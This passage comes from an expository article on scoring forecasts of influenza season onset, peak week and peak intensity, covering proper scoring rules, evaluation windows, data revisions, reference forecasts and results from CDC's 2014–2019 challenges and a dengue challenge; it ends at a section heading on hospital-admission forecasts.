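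| Forecast, when the peak is in week 10 | Logarithmic score | Multibin score | Ranked probability score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 on week 10, 0.8 on week 11 | −1.61 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 on week 10, 0.8 on week 12 | −1.61 | −1.61 | 1.28 |
| 0.2 on week 10, 0.8 on week 20 | −1.61 | −1.61 | 6.4 |
| week 11 for certain | −10 | 0 | 1 |
| week 12 for certain | −10 | −10 | 2 |

The logarithmic score rates the first three forecasts equally. The multibin score separates the first from the other two, but it doesn't distinguish a two-week miss from a ten-week one. The ranked probability score ranks all three. For a forecast that puts all its probability on one week, the score equals the error in weeks, so it is fairly easy to explain.

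The score is proper because each week's term is proper. If a forecaster believes there is a probability q that the peak will have come by some week and reports P, her expected penalty for that week is q(1 − P)² + (1 − q)P². This is smallest when P equals q. Honest reporting is therefore best for every week at once, and so for the total. Here are the expected scores of the honest and sharpened reports in Bracher's four examples:

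| Example | Honest report | Sharpened report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The honest report now scores better every time. The score also handles data revisions well, because moving the observed peak by one week changes only one term of the sum and changes the total by at most 1. It needs no floor, since it is still defined when a probability is zero.

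This leniency towards forecasts that gave the outcome zero probability may be unwelcome. In the earlier table, the forecast with all its probability on week 12 has a much better ranked score than the one with 0.2 on week 10 and 0.8 on week 20, even though it gave no probability to the week in which the peak occurred. That is reasonable if errors do more harm the more weeks they are off by. An evaluator who most wants to discourage teams from ruling out what then happens should prefer the logarithmic score.

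Unusual seasons can also dominate an average of ranked scores. A forecast spread evenly over 33 weeks gets a ranked score of 2.7 if the peak falls in the middle week and 10.5 if it falls in the first or last, while its logarithmic score is −3.50 whichever week the peak falls in. Comparing each team's score with that of a reference forecast for the same season therefore helps.

For peak intensity, the same formula works with percentage bins in place of weeks. Halving the bin width roughly doubles the sum, so the evaluator should multiply the sum by the bin width, which gives a score in percentage points. CDC's current forecasts of peak intensity come as quantiles, and the WIS already penalises them according to their distance from the observed value.

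Onset forecasts need more care, because "no onset" has no natural place in the order of weeks. If the evaluator places "no onset" after the last week, a forecast of no onset counts as nearly right when the season starts very late and as badly wrong when it starts early. This may be acceptable, since a very late season and no season are similar for some purposes. Otherwise, the evaluator can score the probability of any onset with the squared error. If an onset occurs, the evaluator also rescales the forecast's weekly probabilities to sum to 1 and adds their ranked score. The total is still a proper score.

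## Choosing which forecasts count and which data to score against

Forecasting the peak gets much easier once it has passed, as the jump in accuracy after the 2013–14 peak showed. An evaluator who averages a season's forecasts must therefore choose how many post-peak forecasts to include, and this choice can affect the score more than the quality of the forecasts does.

Suppose a team makes ten forecasts before the peak, each giving the true week a probability of 0.10, and ten afterwards, each giving it 0.95. Its skill is 0.10 on the first ten, 0.31 on all twenty, and 0.45 with ten more forecasts like the later ones. Late forecasts can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a rival team gives the true week 0.12 before the peak and 0.75 afterwards. It does better while hospitals can still prepare, but its skill on all twenty forecasts is 0.30, lower than the first team's.

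### The windows CDC used

The evaluation window is the set of weeks whose forecasts count towards a score. In 2015–16, CDC's windows for seasonal features opened with the first forecast, which used data up to week 42. Onset forecasts counted until six weeks after onset. Forecasts of peak week and peak intensity counted until one week after the ILI percentage fell below the baseline for good. The dates in McGowan and colleagues give these numbers of forecasts for four locations:

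| Location | Onset week | Onset forecasts that count | Peak week | Peak forecasts without data for the peak week | Peak forecasts with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 3 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Region 3 | 47 | 12 | 10 | 20 | 9 |
| Region 5 | 7 | 24 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Region 6 | 47 | 12 | 7 | 17 | 7 |

The nation and Region 3 peaked in the same week, but Region 3 stayed above its baseline longer, so more of its late forecasts counted. A team that gave the true peak week a probability of 0.10 until the data reached that week, and 0.95 from then on, would have had a skill of 0.16 for the nation and 0.20 for Region 3.

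The difference between seasons can be larger. In 2014–15, peak forecasts counted until the data showed the last week above the baseline (Biggerstaff, Johansson and colleagues, 2018, *Results from the second year of a collaborative effort to forecast influenza*). The national peak came early, in week 52, and 15 of the 26 forecasts that counted came on or after the day CDC published that week's figure. The same team would have had a skill of 0.37. An evaluator comparing its national results for the two seasons would conclude that it had become much worse at forecasting peaks by 2015–16.

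CDC chose the windows for both seasons after the fact, aiming to cover the weeks when forecasts would have been most useful. This can raise suspicion, because someone who has seen the forecasts could pick a window that favors a particular team. Biggerstaff and colleagues also published scores for the whole forecasting period, so readers can check how much the window mattered. A better approach is to announce before the season how the window will be set, even though its dates will depend on what happens. The rule also has to cover seasons without an onset, and later studies of the challenges count every week of those seasons.

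Some forecasts made after the peak may be worth counting. McGowan and colleagues argue that recognising the turn from rising to falling activity is critical for decision-makers, since data arrive late and CDC revises them. Just after the highest value so far, nobody can be sure that a higher one won't follow. Two months later, when activity is close to the baseline, a correct forecast of the peak week has little value.

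### Grouping forecasts by time before the peak

Evaluators can separate easy forecasts from hard ones by grouping them by how many weeks before or after the peak they were made, then scoring each group. Reich, Brooks and colleagues did this for 22 models over seven seasons in *A collaborative multiyear, multimodel assessment of seasonal influenza forecasting*. One week before the peak, three models gave an average probability of at least 0.3 to the period within one week of the true peak. In the peak week, 14 did. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts* scored a combined forecast the same way for 2017–18. The forecast gave the correct peak intensity an average probability of 0.05 or 0.06 four to six weeks ahead, and over 0.70 from the peak week on.

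Another option is to score only forecasts made before the peak. Henríquez and colleagues looked at their model's forecasts one month, two weeks and one week before the peak at each hospital in Santiago. Here are the errors for 2023, with negative numbers for forecasts that were too early or too low:

| Hospital | Date, 1 month before | Date, 2 weeks before | Date, 1 week before | Daily admissions, 2 weeks before | Daily admissions, 1 week before |
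| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luis Calvo Mackenna | −2 days | +5 days | +3 days | −10 | −4 |
| Exequiel González Cortés | −1 day | −5 days | +10 days | −11 | −3 |
| Félix Bulnes | no forecast | +9 days | +14 days | −9 | 0 |
| Roberto del Río | −19 days | −27 days | −24 days | −3 | −2 |

Forecasts of the peak's height improved a lot in the last week, but forecasts of its date did not. Two weeks before the peak at Roberto del Río, the model put the peak 13 days in the past. An average over the whole season would have hidden this error, because it would have included forecasts made once the real peak was in the data.

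Leaving gaps like the one at Félix Bulnes out of the average would overstate the model's performance, as with any missing forecasts. The model makes no forecast until admissions are accelerating, and in 2024 it had none for any of the four hospitals a month ahead.

### When the peak decides which forecasts count

A window that ends at the peak creates a different problem, because its length depends on the outcome. Suppose a forecaster thinks the peak is equally likely to fall in week 5 or week 15, and the evaluator averages the season's logarithmic scores up to and including the peak week. If the peak comes early, her first forecast is one of five and makes up a fifth of the average. If it comes late, that forecast makes up only a fifteenth. When she puts probability p on week 5 and the rest on week 15, her first forecast adds this much to her expected score:

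½ × (1/5) × ln(p) + ½ × (1/15) × ln(1 − p)

The sum is highest when p is (1/5) / (1/5 + 1/15), or 0.75, so she should report a 75% chance of an early peak even though she believes the chance is 50%. The same is true of her other forecasts until she learns whether week 5 was the peak. If she then knows the answer for certain, her expected score for the season is −0.375, compared with −0.462 if she reports honestly.

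CDC's onset windows had this property. In 2015–16, 12 forecasts counted in a region with onset in week 47 and 24 in a region with onset in week 7. To get the best average score for a region, a forecaster who thought those two weeks equally likely would have had to put two-thirds of her probability on week 47. Teams could not have calculated this exactly, because CDC had not yet chosen the windows. The windows for peak forecasts varied much less, from 24 to 29 forecasts, so they gave less reason to misreport.

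Pooling many seasons removes most of this distortion if the evaluator adds up all the scores and divides once by the total number of forecasts. Suppose nine other seasons contribute 90 forecasts. The first forecast then has a weight of 1/95 if the peak is early and 1/105 if it is late, so the best report is 0.525, and it gets closer to 0.5 as more seasons are added. But if the evaluator averages the scores within each season and then averages the season means, the best report remains 0.75 however many seasons are pooled.

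Pooling scores across seasons also fails to reward honest forecasts when the outcome decides whether a forecast counts. Suppose that in week 8 a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that week 7 was the peak and a 40% chance that week 10 will be. If only forecasts made before the peak count, hers will count only if the peak is in week 10. She therefore gets the best expected score by giving week 10 a 100% chance, however many seasons are pooled.

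Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, describe the general problem. People tend to judge forecasters after a disaster, and if only disasters count, it pays to predict one every time. If an evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y, the best report is no longer the forecaster's belief g(y). It is proportional to:

w(y) × g(y)

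In the first example, the weights are 1/5 and 1/15. In the second, they are 0 for week 7 and 1 for week 10.

Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One forecaster knew everything that could be known beforehand. Another, the "extremist", had the same information but always added 2.5 to the forecast. Over all outcomes, the mean absolute error was 0.64 for the first forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.16 against 1.35. This advantage disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, but the peak of an influenza season is not, at least in autumn.

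An evaluator who asks which team best foresaw the severe seasons may reward the team that always forecasts a severe one. Sorting by outcome also makes good forecasts look biased, even when no team is trying to win. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that forecasts for events that turned out to be extreme will look too mild, even when the forecast probabilities are reliable overall. This effect may partly explain why Australia's COVID-19 forecasts were often too low in the weeks before a peak and too high close to it, since nobody could have known at the time which weeks were close to a peak.

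Scores grouped by time before the peak have the same weakness. A team that always said the peak was four weeks away would get a perfect score on forecasts made four weeks before it. These scores can show how accuracy changes as the peak approaches, if the evaluator reports every group, but they shouldn't be used to rank teams.

For a ranking, the evaluator can score forecasts from the same calendar weeks every season, such as all those made by the end of December. The evaluator can also select forecasts using a condition that forecasters can check on the day they forecast, such as whether the published data have reached the baseline. With either rule, some forecasts will still be easy in an early season, but forecasters cannot gain by misreporting their beliefs.

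An evaluator who cares most about severe seasons can put the weights on thresholds instead of outcomes. For the ranked probability score of peak intensity, this gives:

weighted score = Σ w(k) × (P(k) − O(k))²

Here w(k) could be 1 for every bin above 5% and 0 for those below. Every season counts, and the score remains proper because the weights don't depend on the outcome. In the simulation, such a score gave the extremist 0.575 and the well-informed forecaster 0.018, where lower is better. But a forecaster who ignored all current information got 0.019, so the score barely rewarded the use of that information. Lerch and colleagues found in several of their experiments that weighted scores were no better than ordinary ones at telling a correct forecast from a wrong one.

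### First reports and final data

CDC first publishes a week's ILI percentage about a week later and revises it as more providers report. Reich and colleagues found that nearly 90% of first reports were within half a percentage point of the final figure. Revisions were larger than that for under 1% of first reports in Region 5 but over 51% in Region 9.

Revisions moved the 2015–16 onset in Region 2 twice. Early in 2016, the data showed onset in week 2. A revision around week 12 moved it back to week 51 of 2015, and another in week 21 moved it forward to week 4 of 2016. This final figure came out 11 weeks after the window for onset forecasts had closed in week 10.

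Week 2 was just outside the one-week tolerance that CDC allowed that year. A team that trusted the published data could have put all its probability on week 2 as soon as it had the figures for week 4. It would then have scored −10 on seven of the 21 forecasts that counted, and its skill would have been below 0.04 even if the other 14 had been perfect. The median skill for onset in Region 2 was 0.003, the lowest of the 11 locations. Region 4's was almost as low, at 0.004, so the revisions may not be the only reason for Region 2's low skill.

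Peak forecasts can have the same problem. In 2017–18, the combined forecast's accuracy on the peak week in Region 7 dropped sharply just after the peak, when CDC revised the figures for the surrounding weeks. Across all targets, Reich and colleagues estimate that skill was 0.29 lower when the latest figure was 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points too low than when it was roughly right, and 0.24 lower when the figure was 1.5 to 2.5 points too high.

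Final data are a better standard than first reports. Scoring against first reports would give results sooner and avoid penalizing forecasters for later revisions, but it would also reward them for predicting reporting errors, which doesn't help hospitals. Scoring against final data is still fair because every team sees the same first reports.

Revisions can continue after the season, so "final" data is ambiguous without a date. CDC's rules for 2015–16 specified the data it published in week 28, in July. For 2014–15, CDC used the data from week 34, and Reich and colleagues scored all seven of their seasons against data from 27 September 2017. Two studies of the same season can therefore use different observed values. An evaluator should set the date in advance and keep a copy of the data, so that nobody can choose the version that favours a particular model.

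Tests on past seasons need old versions of the data too. A model that forecasts from December using the final December figures has an advantage that no real forecaster had. An archive lets researchers retrieve the data as they stood in any week since the 2014–15 season. For earlier seasons, which make up four of the seven in Reich and colleagues' study, teams sometimes had to use later versions, so their scores for those seasons may be somewhat too high.

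Some evaluators also smooth the data before reading the peak. Henríquez and colleagues used 15-day averages because a single bad day matters less to a hospital than sustained pressure. But smoothing lowers the peak. A three-week average of the invented season peaks at 473 cases instead of 600, so a forecast of 600 would appear 127 cases too high. The evaluator has to smooth the forecast curve as well, or tell forecasters that the target is the smoothed peak.

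### Building a historical-average forecast

A score is easier to judge beside that of a reference forecast that uses only past seasons. CDC's historical average for 2015–16 drew on the seasons from 1997–98 to 2014–15, without the 2009–10 pandemic, which left 17. For each feature, the method was:

- **Peak week:** read the peak week of each past season, then spread some of its probability over nearby weeks.
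- **Peak intensity:** do the same with the highest ILI percentage of each season, and add up the probability in each bin.
- **Onset week:** set the probability of "no onset" to the share of past seasons without one, then spread the rest around the past onset weeks.

CDC had only seven seasons of onset data, because its regional baselines start in 2007–08. If one of those seven seasons had no onset, the forecast would assign a probability of 0.14 to "no onset" and divide the remaining 0.86 among the weeks.

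CDC did the spreading with a kernel density estimate, which places a small bell curve on each past value and averages the curves. A simpler version leaves half of each season's probability on its own week and moves a quarter to the week on either side. For four past seasons that peaked in weeks 4, 5, 5 and 8, this gives:

| Week | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
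| Share of past peaks | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| After spreading | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

Without spreading, a peak in week 6 would score −10. With it, the score is −2.08.

The past seasons used to build the reference forecast must not include the season being scored. Biggerstaff and colleagues say they built their 2014–15 onset reference from the 2007–08 to 2014–15 seasons, which would include the scored season. This may be a misprint, since the range for the other features stops at 2013–14. With so few seasons, including the scored one could noticeably improve the reference and make the teams' forecasts look worse by comparison.

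CDC's historical average also stays the same all season. It keeps giving probability to weeks that the data have ruled out, so almost any model that uses the data will beat it after the peak. If the average gives the true week 0.10 throughout, its skill is 0.10 in any window. The team from the start of this section has a skill of 0.31 on all twenty forecasts, so it looks three times as good as the average, even though it also gave the true week 0.10 before the peak.

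A reference that uses the season's data would be harder to beat, because a team could not beat it just by looking up the peak. Suppose that after week 6 in the example, week 4 has the highest value so far. The evaluator can remove weeks 3, 5 and 6 and rescale the rest, which raises week 4 from 0.25 to 0.50 and leaves 0.50 for weeks 7 to 9. For peak intensity, the evaluator can remove every bin below the highest value so far. Leaving a little probability on the removed outcomes protects the reference if the data are later revised.

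## What the scores showed in the influenza challenges of 2014 to 2019

Many models failed to beat CDC's historical average, which uses no data from the season being forecast. In 2014–15, the first challenge that CDC scored on probabilities, only one of seven models beat it on peak intensity. A year later, only one of 14 beat it on onset week. Models that did poorly on one feature often did well on another or on the weekly forecasts.

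### 2014–15: an early, severe season

Five teams ran the seven models and submitted forecasts 32 times, from 20 October 2014 to 25 May 2015. They gave probabilities for single weeks and for ILI percentages in bins one percentage point wide. The national season began in week 47 and peaked in week 52 at 6.0%. Biggerstaff and colleagues report these national skills, where the last column averages the forecasts one to four weeks ahead:

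| Model | Onset week | Peak week | Peak intensity | Weekly forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | below 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.27 | 0.08 | below 0.01 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| E | 0.41 | 0.31 | below 0.01 | 0.38 |
| F | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| G | 0.03 | 0.18 | below 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Median | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
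| Historical average | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

A different model led on each of the three seasonal features. Model B won the challenge with the best skill on the three features combined, but it came sixth of seven on the weekly forecasts. If all seven national targets had counted equally, Model F would have come first with a skill of 0.21, although it did not lead on any target, and Model B would have scored about 0.09.

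Four models beat the historical average on onset and six beat it on peak week. Most of the gain came late, as skill on the seasonal features was generally low from October to December, and several models' forecasts became much more confident only when CDC published the data showing the onset or peak. Before then, models B and E more consistently gave a high probability to the correct onset week, and models B and D to the correct peak week.

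The bins may partly explain the poor results for peak intensity. The exact peak was 5.99%, which falls in the bin from 5% up to 6%. A team that expected 6.0% could have put most of its probability in the next bin up, which did not count toward its score. But the bins alone cannot explain why three models had a skill below 0.01. A model would still have had a skill of 0.015 if it had scored −10 on the 11 forecasts made before the day CDC published the peak and perfectly on the 15 made from that day on. So these three models must have kept assigning too little probability to the correct bin after the peak had appeared in the data.

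In the regions, the best skill on the three features combined ranged from 0.09 in Region 1 to 0.36 in Region 4. The historical average had a skill of 0.11 in Region 1, so no model beat it there.

### 2015–16: a late, mild season

The next season began in week 3 and peaked in week 10, at 3.6%. Eleven teams entered 14 models. CDC narrowed the percentage bins to half a point and began counting the bins on either side of the observed one. These are some of the national results from McGowan and colleagues, with the skill of a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over all the bins added for comparison:

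| Model | Onset week | Peak week | Peak intensity | 1 week ahead | Weekly forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.523 | 0.107 | 0.114 |
| B | 0.179 | 0.204 | 0.515 | 0.612 | 0.492 |
| E | 0.045 | 0.072 | 0.655 | 0.707 | 0.626 |
| F | 0.038 | 0.072 | 0.647 | 0.893 | 0.695 |
| Median of all 14 | 0.037 | 0.030 | 0.301 | 0.655 | 0.366 |
| Average of all forecasts | 0.115 | 0.134 | 0.505 | 0.719 | 0.585 |
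| Historical average | 0.108 | 0.054 | 0.268 | 0.406 | 0.404 |
| Even spread | 0.088 | 0.091 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

(The letters do not refer to the same models as in 2014–15.)

Model F, which combined the predictions of many people, had the best skill on weekly forecasts, 0.70, but only 0.07 on peak week. Model B scored highest on both onset and peak week, and it was the only model to beat the historical average on onset. Six models beat the average on peak week and nine on peak intensity. Nine beat it on forecasts one week ahead, but only three did on forecasts four weeks ahead.

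Model B's method may help explain its lead on timing. It started with forecasts based on past seasons and switched to a machine-learning model partway through the season. Broad early forecasts would have protected it from the heavy penalties for confidently but wrongly predicting an early season.

Model A ranked in the better half of models on peak intensity but scored close to zero on onset and peak week, and its weekly forecasts were worse than the historical average. Eleven of the 14 models came first in at least one of the 77 combinations of target and location, which covered the nation and the ten regions.

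The median skills of 0.30 for peak intensity and 0.03 for peak week are not directly comparable as measures of forecasting difficulty, because the first depends on bins of half a percentage point and the second on bins of a week.

Comparing the models with the even spread is a rough way around this. The even spread, which gives every week the same probability, would have earned about 0.09 on peak week, and ten of the 14 models scored lower. On peak intensity the median model had nearly three times the skill of an even spread, but an even spread is easy to beat there because it puts probability on peaks of up to 13% and beyond, while the highest national peak on record was 7.7%. The median model was only slightly better than the historical average on peak intensity, and it was clearly worse on both timing features.

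Late entries also lowered the medians. Four models started after the first week, and CDC scored missing forecasts as −10. Model N started in week 4 of 2016, so it missed 14 of the 20 onset forecasts that counted. Even if its other six forecasts had been perfect, its skill would have been below 0.001 before rounding.

The simple average of all submitted forecasts beat the historical average on all seven national targets. On peak week, its skill was more than four times the median skill. Averaging helps under a logarithmic score because the logarithm of an average is never lower than the average of the logarithms. Suppose one model gives the true week a probability of 0.3 and another gives it 0.003. Their average forecast gives it about 0.15, while the two models' combined skill, which is the geometric mean of their probabilities, is only 0.03.

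### Did forecasts get better or worse?

A comparison of the two seasons has to use one scoring rule. In 2014–15, CDC counted only the probability a forecast gave to the correct bin. Biggerstaff and colleagues define that season's score as ln(p), where p is that probability, so a forecast that gave 0.6 to the correct onset week scored ln(0.6). McGowan and colleagues describe the same rule in a note to their results, but in their methods they write that CDC scored onset and peak week "the same way" in both seasons, which would mean counting three weeks in 2014–15 as well.

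The rescored figures also fit a single bin. When McGowan and colleagues applied the older rule to the 2015–16 forecasts, the best skill fell from 0.18 to 0.04 for onset and from 0.20 to 0.06 for peak week. It would not have changed if the two rules had been the same. With all forecasts under the 2014–15 rule, the two seasons compare as follows:

| | Onset week | Peak week | Peak intensity | 1 week ahead |
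| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median, 2014–15 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Median, 2015–16 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Best model, 2014–15 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Best model, 2015–16 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.63 |

The 2014–15 figures here come from Biggerstaff and colleagues' results for each model. McGowan and colleagues list that season's median skills for the three features as 0.04, 0.25 and 0.02, but these are the averages from the earlier paper, not the medians. McGowan and colleagues also give the best skill for peak intensity in 2014–15 as 0.35 instead of 0.17, without explaining the difference, and so conclude that the best model did no better on peak intensity the following year.

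In both sets of figures, timing forecasts got much worse and one-week-ahead forecasts got better. The worse timing scores probably reflect differences between the seasons rather than a loss of skill. The 2015–16 season was unusually late, and its evaluation window contained far fewer forecasts made after the peak. Its peak was of ordinary height, whereas the 2014–15 peak had been unusually high.

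### Late seasons and sudden gains

In 2015–16, onset forecasts had less skill in regions where the season started late. In the three regions where it began by week 51, the median skill for onset was between 0.26 and 0.46. In the seven where it began in January or February, the highest median was 0.09. Part of this gap comes from the evaluation window, since a later onset adds forecasts made before the event but hardly any made after it. But McGowan and colleagues found lower skill for late onsets and late peaks even after adjusting for the week of each forecast.

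They suggest that very early seasons may be just as hard to forecast, because models learn from past seasons and few of those were very early. However, most models beat the historical average on the 2014–15 peak, which came early, in week 52. In 2015–16, the height of a region's peak relative to its baseline made no significant difference to skill on the seasonal features, but no region had an extreme peak that year.

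Forecasts of the features began to improve substantially two to four weeks before the event. In week 6, no model gave week 10 more than a 50% chance of being the national peak, but by week 10, 36% of the models did. Two to four weeks is enough time to warn hospitals or rearrange shifts, but probably not to run a vaccination campaign, since protection takes about two weeks to build up after the injection.

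The weekly forecasts were most skillful when influenza activity was low and steady. Their skill dipped around week 50 and again around week 10, when the curve changed direction. Averaging weekly skill over a season with many quiet weeks can therefore give a model a good score even if its forecasts fail when hospitals are busiest.

### The best scores through 2017–18

Lutz and colleagues list the best skill on each target in the first four challenges that used the logarithmic score:

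| Season | Models | Onset week | Peak week | Peak intensity | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014–15 | 7 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 2015–16 | 14 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| 2016–17 | 28 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 2017–18 | 29 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

The best skill scores did not improve steadily over these seasons. For peak week, the best score was lowest in 2015–16, when the season was late. For peak intensity, it was lowest in 2014–15 and 2017–18, when the peaks were very high. The timing and height of the peak seem to have affected the scores more than any improvement in the models did.

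The best score also tends to overstate progress, because the best of 29 models will usually look better than the best of seven even if the models are no better on average. The scoring rules also changed: forecasts of peak intensity got credit for a range of one percentage point in 2014–15, 1.5 points in 2015–16 and about 1.1 points after that, and from 2015–16 timing forecasts got credit for three weeks instead of one.

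CDC was still evaluating the 2018–19 challenge in August 2019. IQT Labs' *How well did U.S. peak week forecasts perform in 2018-19?* shows each model's skill at forecasting the national peak week and how that skill varied as teams updated their forecasts.

### Seven seasons and 22 models

Comparing the same models over several seasons avoids some of these problems. Reich and colleagues collected forecasts from 22 models at five institutions for 2010–11 to 2016–17. The teams made the forecasts after the seasons had ended, but fitted each model only to data from before the forecast date. The 11 locations and seven seasons gave 77 regional or national seasons, nine of which had no onset. The scores use the multibin rule, and the last column shows how many models beat the historical average in at least six of the seven seasons.

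| Feature | Historical average | Average of the models | Best model | Models that beat the historical average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Onset week | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 8 |
| Peak week | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 15 |
| Peak intensity | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 12 |

The best models did two to three times as well as the historical average on every feature. This is stronger evidence of skill than any one challenge provides, though some of the advantage comes from forecasts made after the event. Before the peak, only one model assigned an average probability above 0.3 to values within half a percentage point of the true peak intensity, compared with four models in the peak week.

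Even the best models were unreliable in any given season. For peak week, the skill of the model with the best average ranged from 0.01 to 0.67 across the regions and seasons. For onset, the best model's skill ranged from 0.03 to 0.81.

The ranking again depended on the target. A Columbia University model had the best average score on the weekly forecasts, and a Los Alamos National Laboratory model had the best on the seasonal features. In all 11 locations, the Columbia model scored at least as well as the Los Alamos model on the weekly forecasts and worse on the seasonal features. This is better evidence than a reversal in a single season, although the 11 locations are not independent tests because neighbouring regions tend to have similar seasons.

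The type of model mattered less. Over seven seasons, the three best statistical models scored almost the same as the three best mechanistic models, which simulate how the disease spreads, on onset (0.23 against 0.22) and peak week (0.34 against 0.32). The gap was larger for peak intensity (0.32 against 0.27). In 2015–16, however, statistical models did significantly better than mechanistic models on peak week.

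Lu and Meyer (2020), in *Forecasting Flu Activity in the United States*, used the ordinary logarithmic score in a separate comparison of several methods for forecasting the national peaks of 2014–15 to 2017–18. They included a "naive" forecast based on the same calendar weeks of past seasons. It was one of the two worst methods for weekly forecasts but came second for peak intensity, where a statistical test found no evidence that it was worse than the best method.

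Lu and Meyer also separately scored the forecasts made before the peak. In the late season of 2015–16, only the naive forecast and a method called KCDE beat an even spread on peak week. These two were also the only ones to beat it on both peak week and peak intensity in all four seasons. No method consistently beat the naive forecast.

This result is less encouraging than that of Reich and colleagues, who compared 22 models and found that a version of KCDE was the best on peak week. Lu and Meyer had only four national peaks, so a single odd season could change their ranking. They also used final data throughout, which should have made forecasting easier for methods that use the current season. Their results suggest that much of a model's lead over past averages can disappear when only forecasts made before the peak are scored.

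### The combined forecast of 2017–18

The FluSight Network, a group of four research teams, tried to improve on CDC's simple average by giving more weight to models that had done well before. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts* describes how the teams combined 21 models. They chose the weights that would have given the best combined score over the previous seven seasons, and used separate sets for weekly forecasts and seasonal features.

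The two sets of weights were quite different. For weekly forecasts, one model got 42% of the weight. For seasonal features, six models shared nearly all the weight, with at least 11% each and a maximum of 26% for the Los Alamos model. But separate weights hardly improved the overall score. In tests on past seasons, the combination had a skill of 0.406 with two sets of weights, 0.400 with a single set and 0.404 with a separate set for each of the seven targets. With only seven past seasons to learn from, finer weights can fit chance patterns in those seasons.

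The teams chose the version with two sets before the 2017–18 season and submitted its forecasts in real time. The season was a hard test, because its national peak was about as high as the two highest since 1997. In Regions 2 and 4, the peak was more than 20% above any earlier one. The combined forecast had an overall skill of 0.337, against 0.321 for CDC's simple average. It beat all 21 of its component models and came second of the 29 entries, behind a combination of human judgements.

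Results on the individual features were mixed. The point forecasts of onset were on average 0.38 weeks late, though early and late errors cancel in that average. Four to six weeks before the peak, the combined forecast gave the true peak intensity a lower probability than it had in past seasons, but it gave a higher one once the peak arrived. After the peak, its skill in forecasting peak week stayed above 0.75 in more than half of the regions. Its forecasts of the peak tended to be too narrow that season, so the true value fell outside the likely range too often.

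The combined forecast beat the historical average throughout the season. It also performed more consistently than CDC's simple average and the best earlier model from each of the four teams. It was the only one of the six that never came last across the 77 combinations of target and location. CDC adopted it as its main forecast for 2018–19.

### Peak forecasts for dengue

A US government project on dengue, a viral disease spread by mosquitoes, collected forecasts of similar features and had similar problems. *An open challenge to advance probabilistic forecasting for dengue epidemics* (Johansson, Apfeldorf and colleagues, 2019) compared 16 teams' forecasts for Iquitos in Peru and San Juan in Puerto Rico. The teams forecast the peak week, the number of cases in that week and the season's total. They made these forecasts every four weeks for eight past seasons, and the organisers withheld the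 data for four of those seasons until the models were final.

The project used the ordinary logarithmic score, with 52 bins for peak week and 11 for each of the other two features. A forecast that spreads probability evenly across the bins therefore scores −3.95 on peak week and −2.40 on peak height. Johansson and colleagues estimate that each extra bin lowered the score by about 0.026, or roughly 1.05 for the 41 extra bins. They conclude that peak week probably scored lower because of the challenge's design, and that the lower scores do not show that timing is harder to predict than size.

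In the first 24 weeks of the season, many forecasts scored worse than one that gave every outcome equal probability. Only the average of all the forecasts beat that benchmark on every feature in both cities. The organisers' simple statistical comparison model was hard to beat on peak week. Different teams led on different features, as in the influenza challenges. Iquitos had no distinct peak in 2011–12, a problem that rarely arises for national influenza, so the organisers did not score peak height there that season.

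Late peaks lowered the scores here too, by about 0.05 for each week of delay. High peaks lowered them more clearly than in the 2015–16 influenza season. When a city's peak was one standard deviation higher, the score fell by 0.43, so forecasts gave the true outcome about a third less probability. In San Juan, a quiet season may have a few hundred confirmed cases in total, while a large epidemic can bring hundreds in a single week, so the teams' forecasts were worst in the seasons that threaten to overwhelm hospitals.

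## Peak forecasts of hospital admissions since 2021

The COVID-19 pandemic made the ILI percentage harder to interpret, because it changed who goes to the doctor and because COVID-19 can itself cause influenza-like illness. From 2021–22, CDC instead asked teams to forecast the number of patients admitted to hospital each week with confirmed influenza, one to four weeks ahead. Teams submitted quantiles, and CDC switched to scoring them with the WIS, which penalises both wide intervals and intervals that miss the observed value. Onset week, peak week and peak intensity were no longer targets.

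The new data had almost no history because they came from a reporting system that the government set up during the pandemic. Hospitals did not have to report influenza admissions until 2 February 2022, partway through the first season. Unlike CDC's historical average, its reference forecast for admissions doesn't need past seasons. It repeats the latest weekly value for every week ahead, with a range around it. CDC calls this forecast its "baseline model", but it is unrelated to the baseline that defines onset. CDC compares each model with the reference forecast using relative WIS, which in its simplest version is the model's WIS divided by the reference forecast's. A value below 1 means the model did better.

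### A reference forecast that is always late

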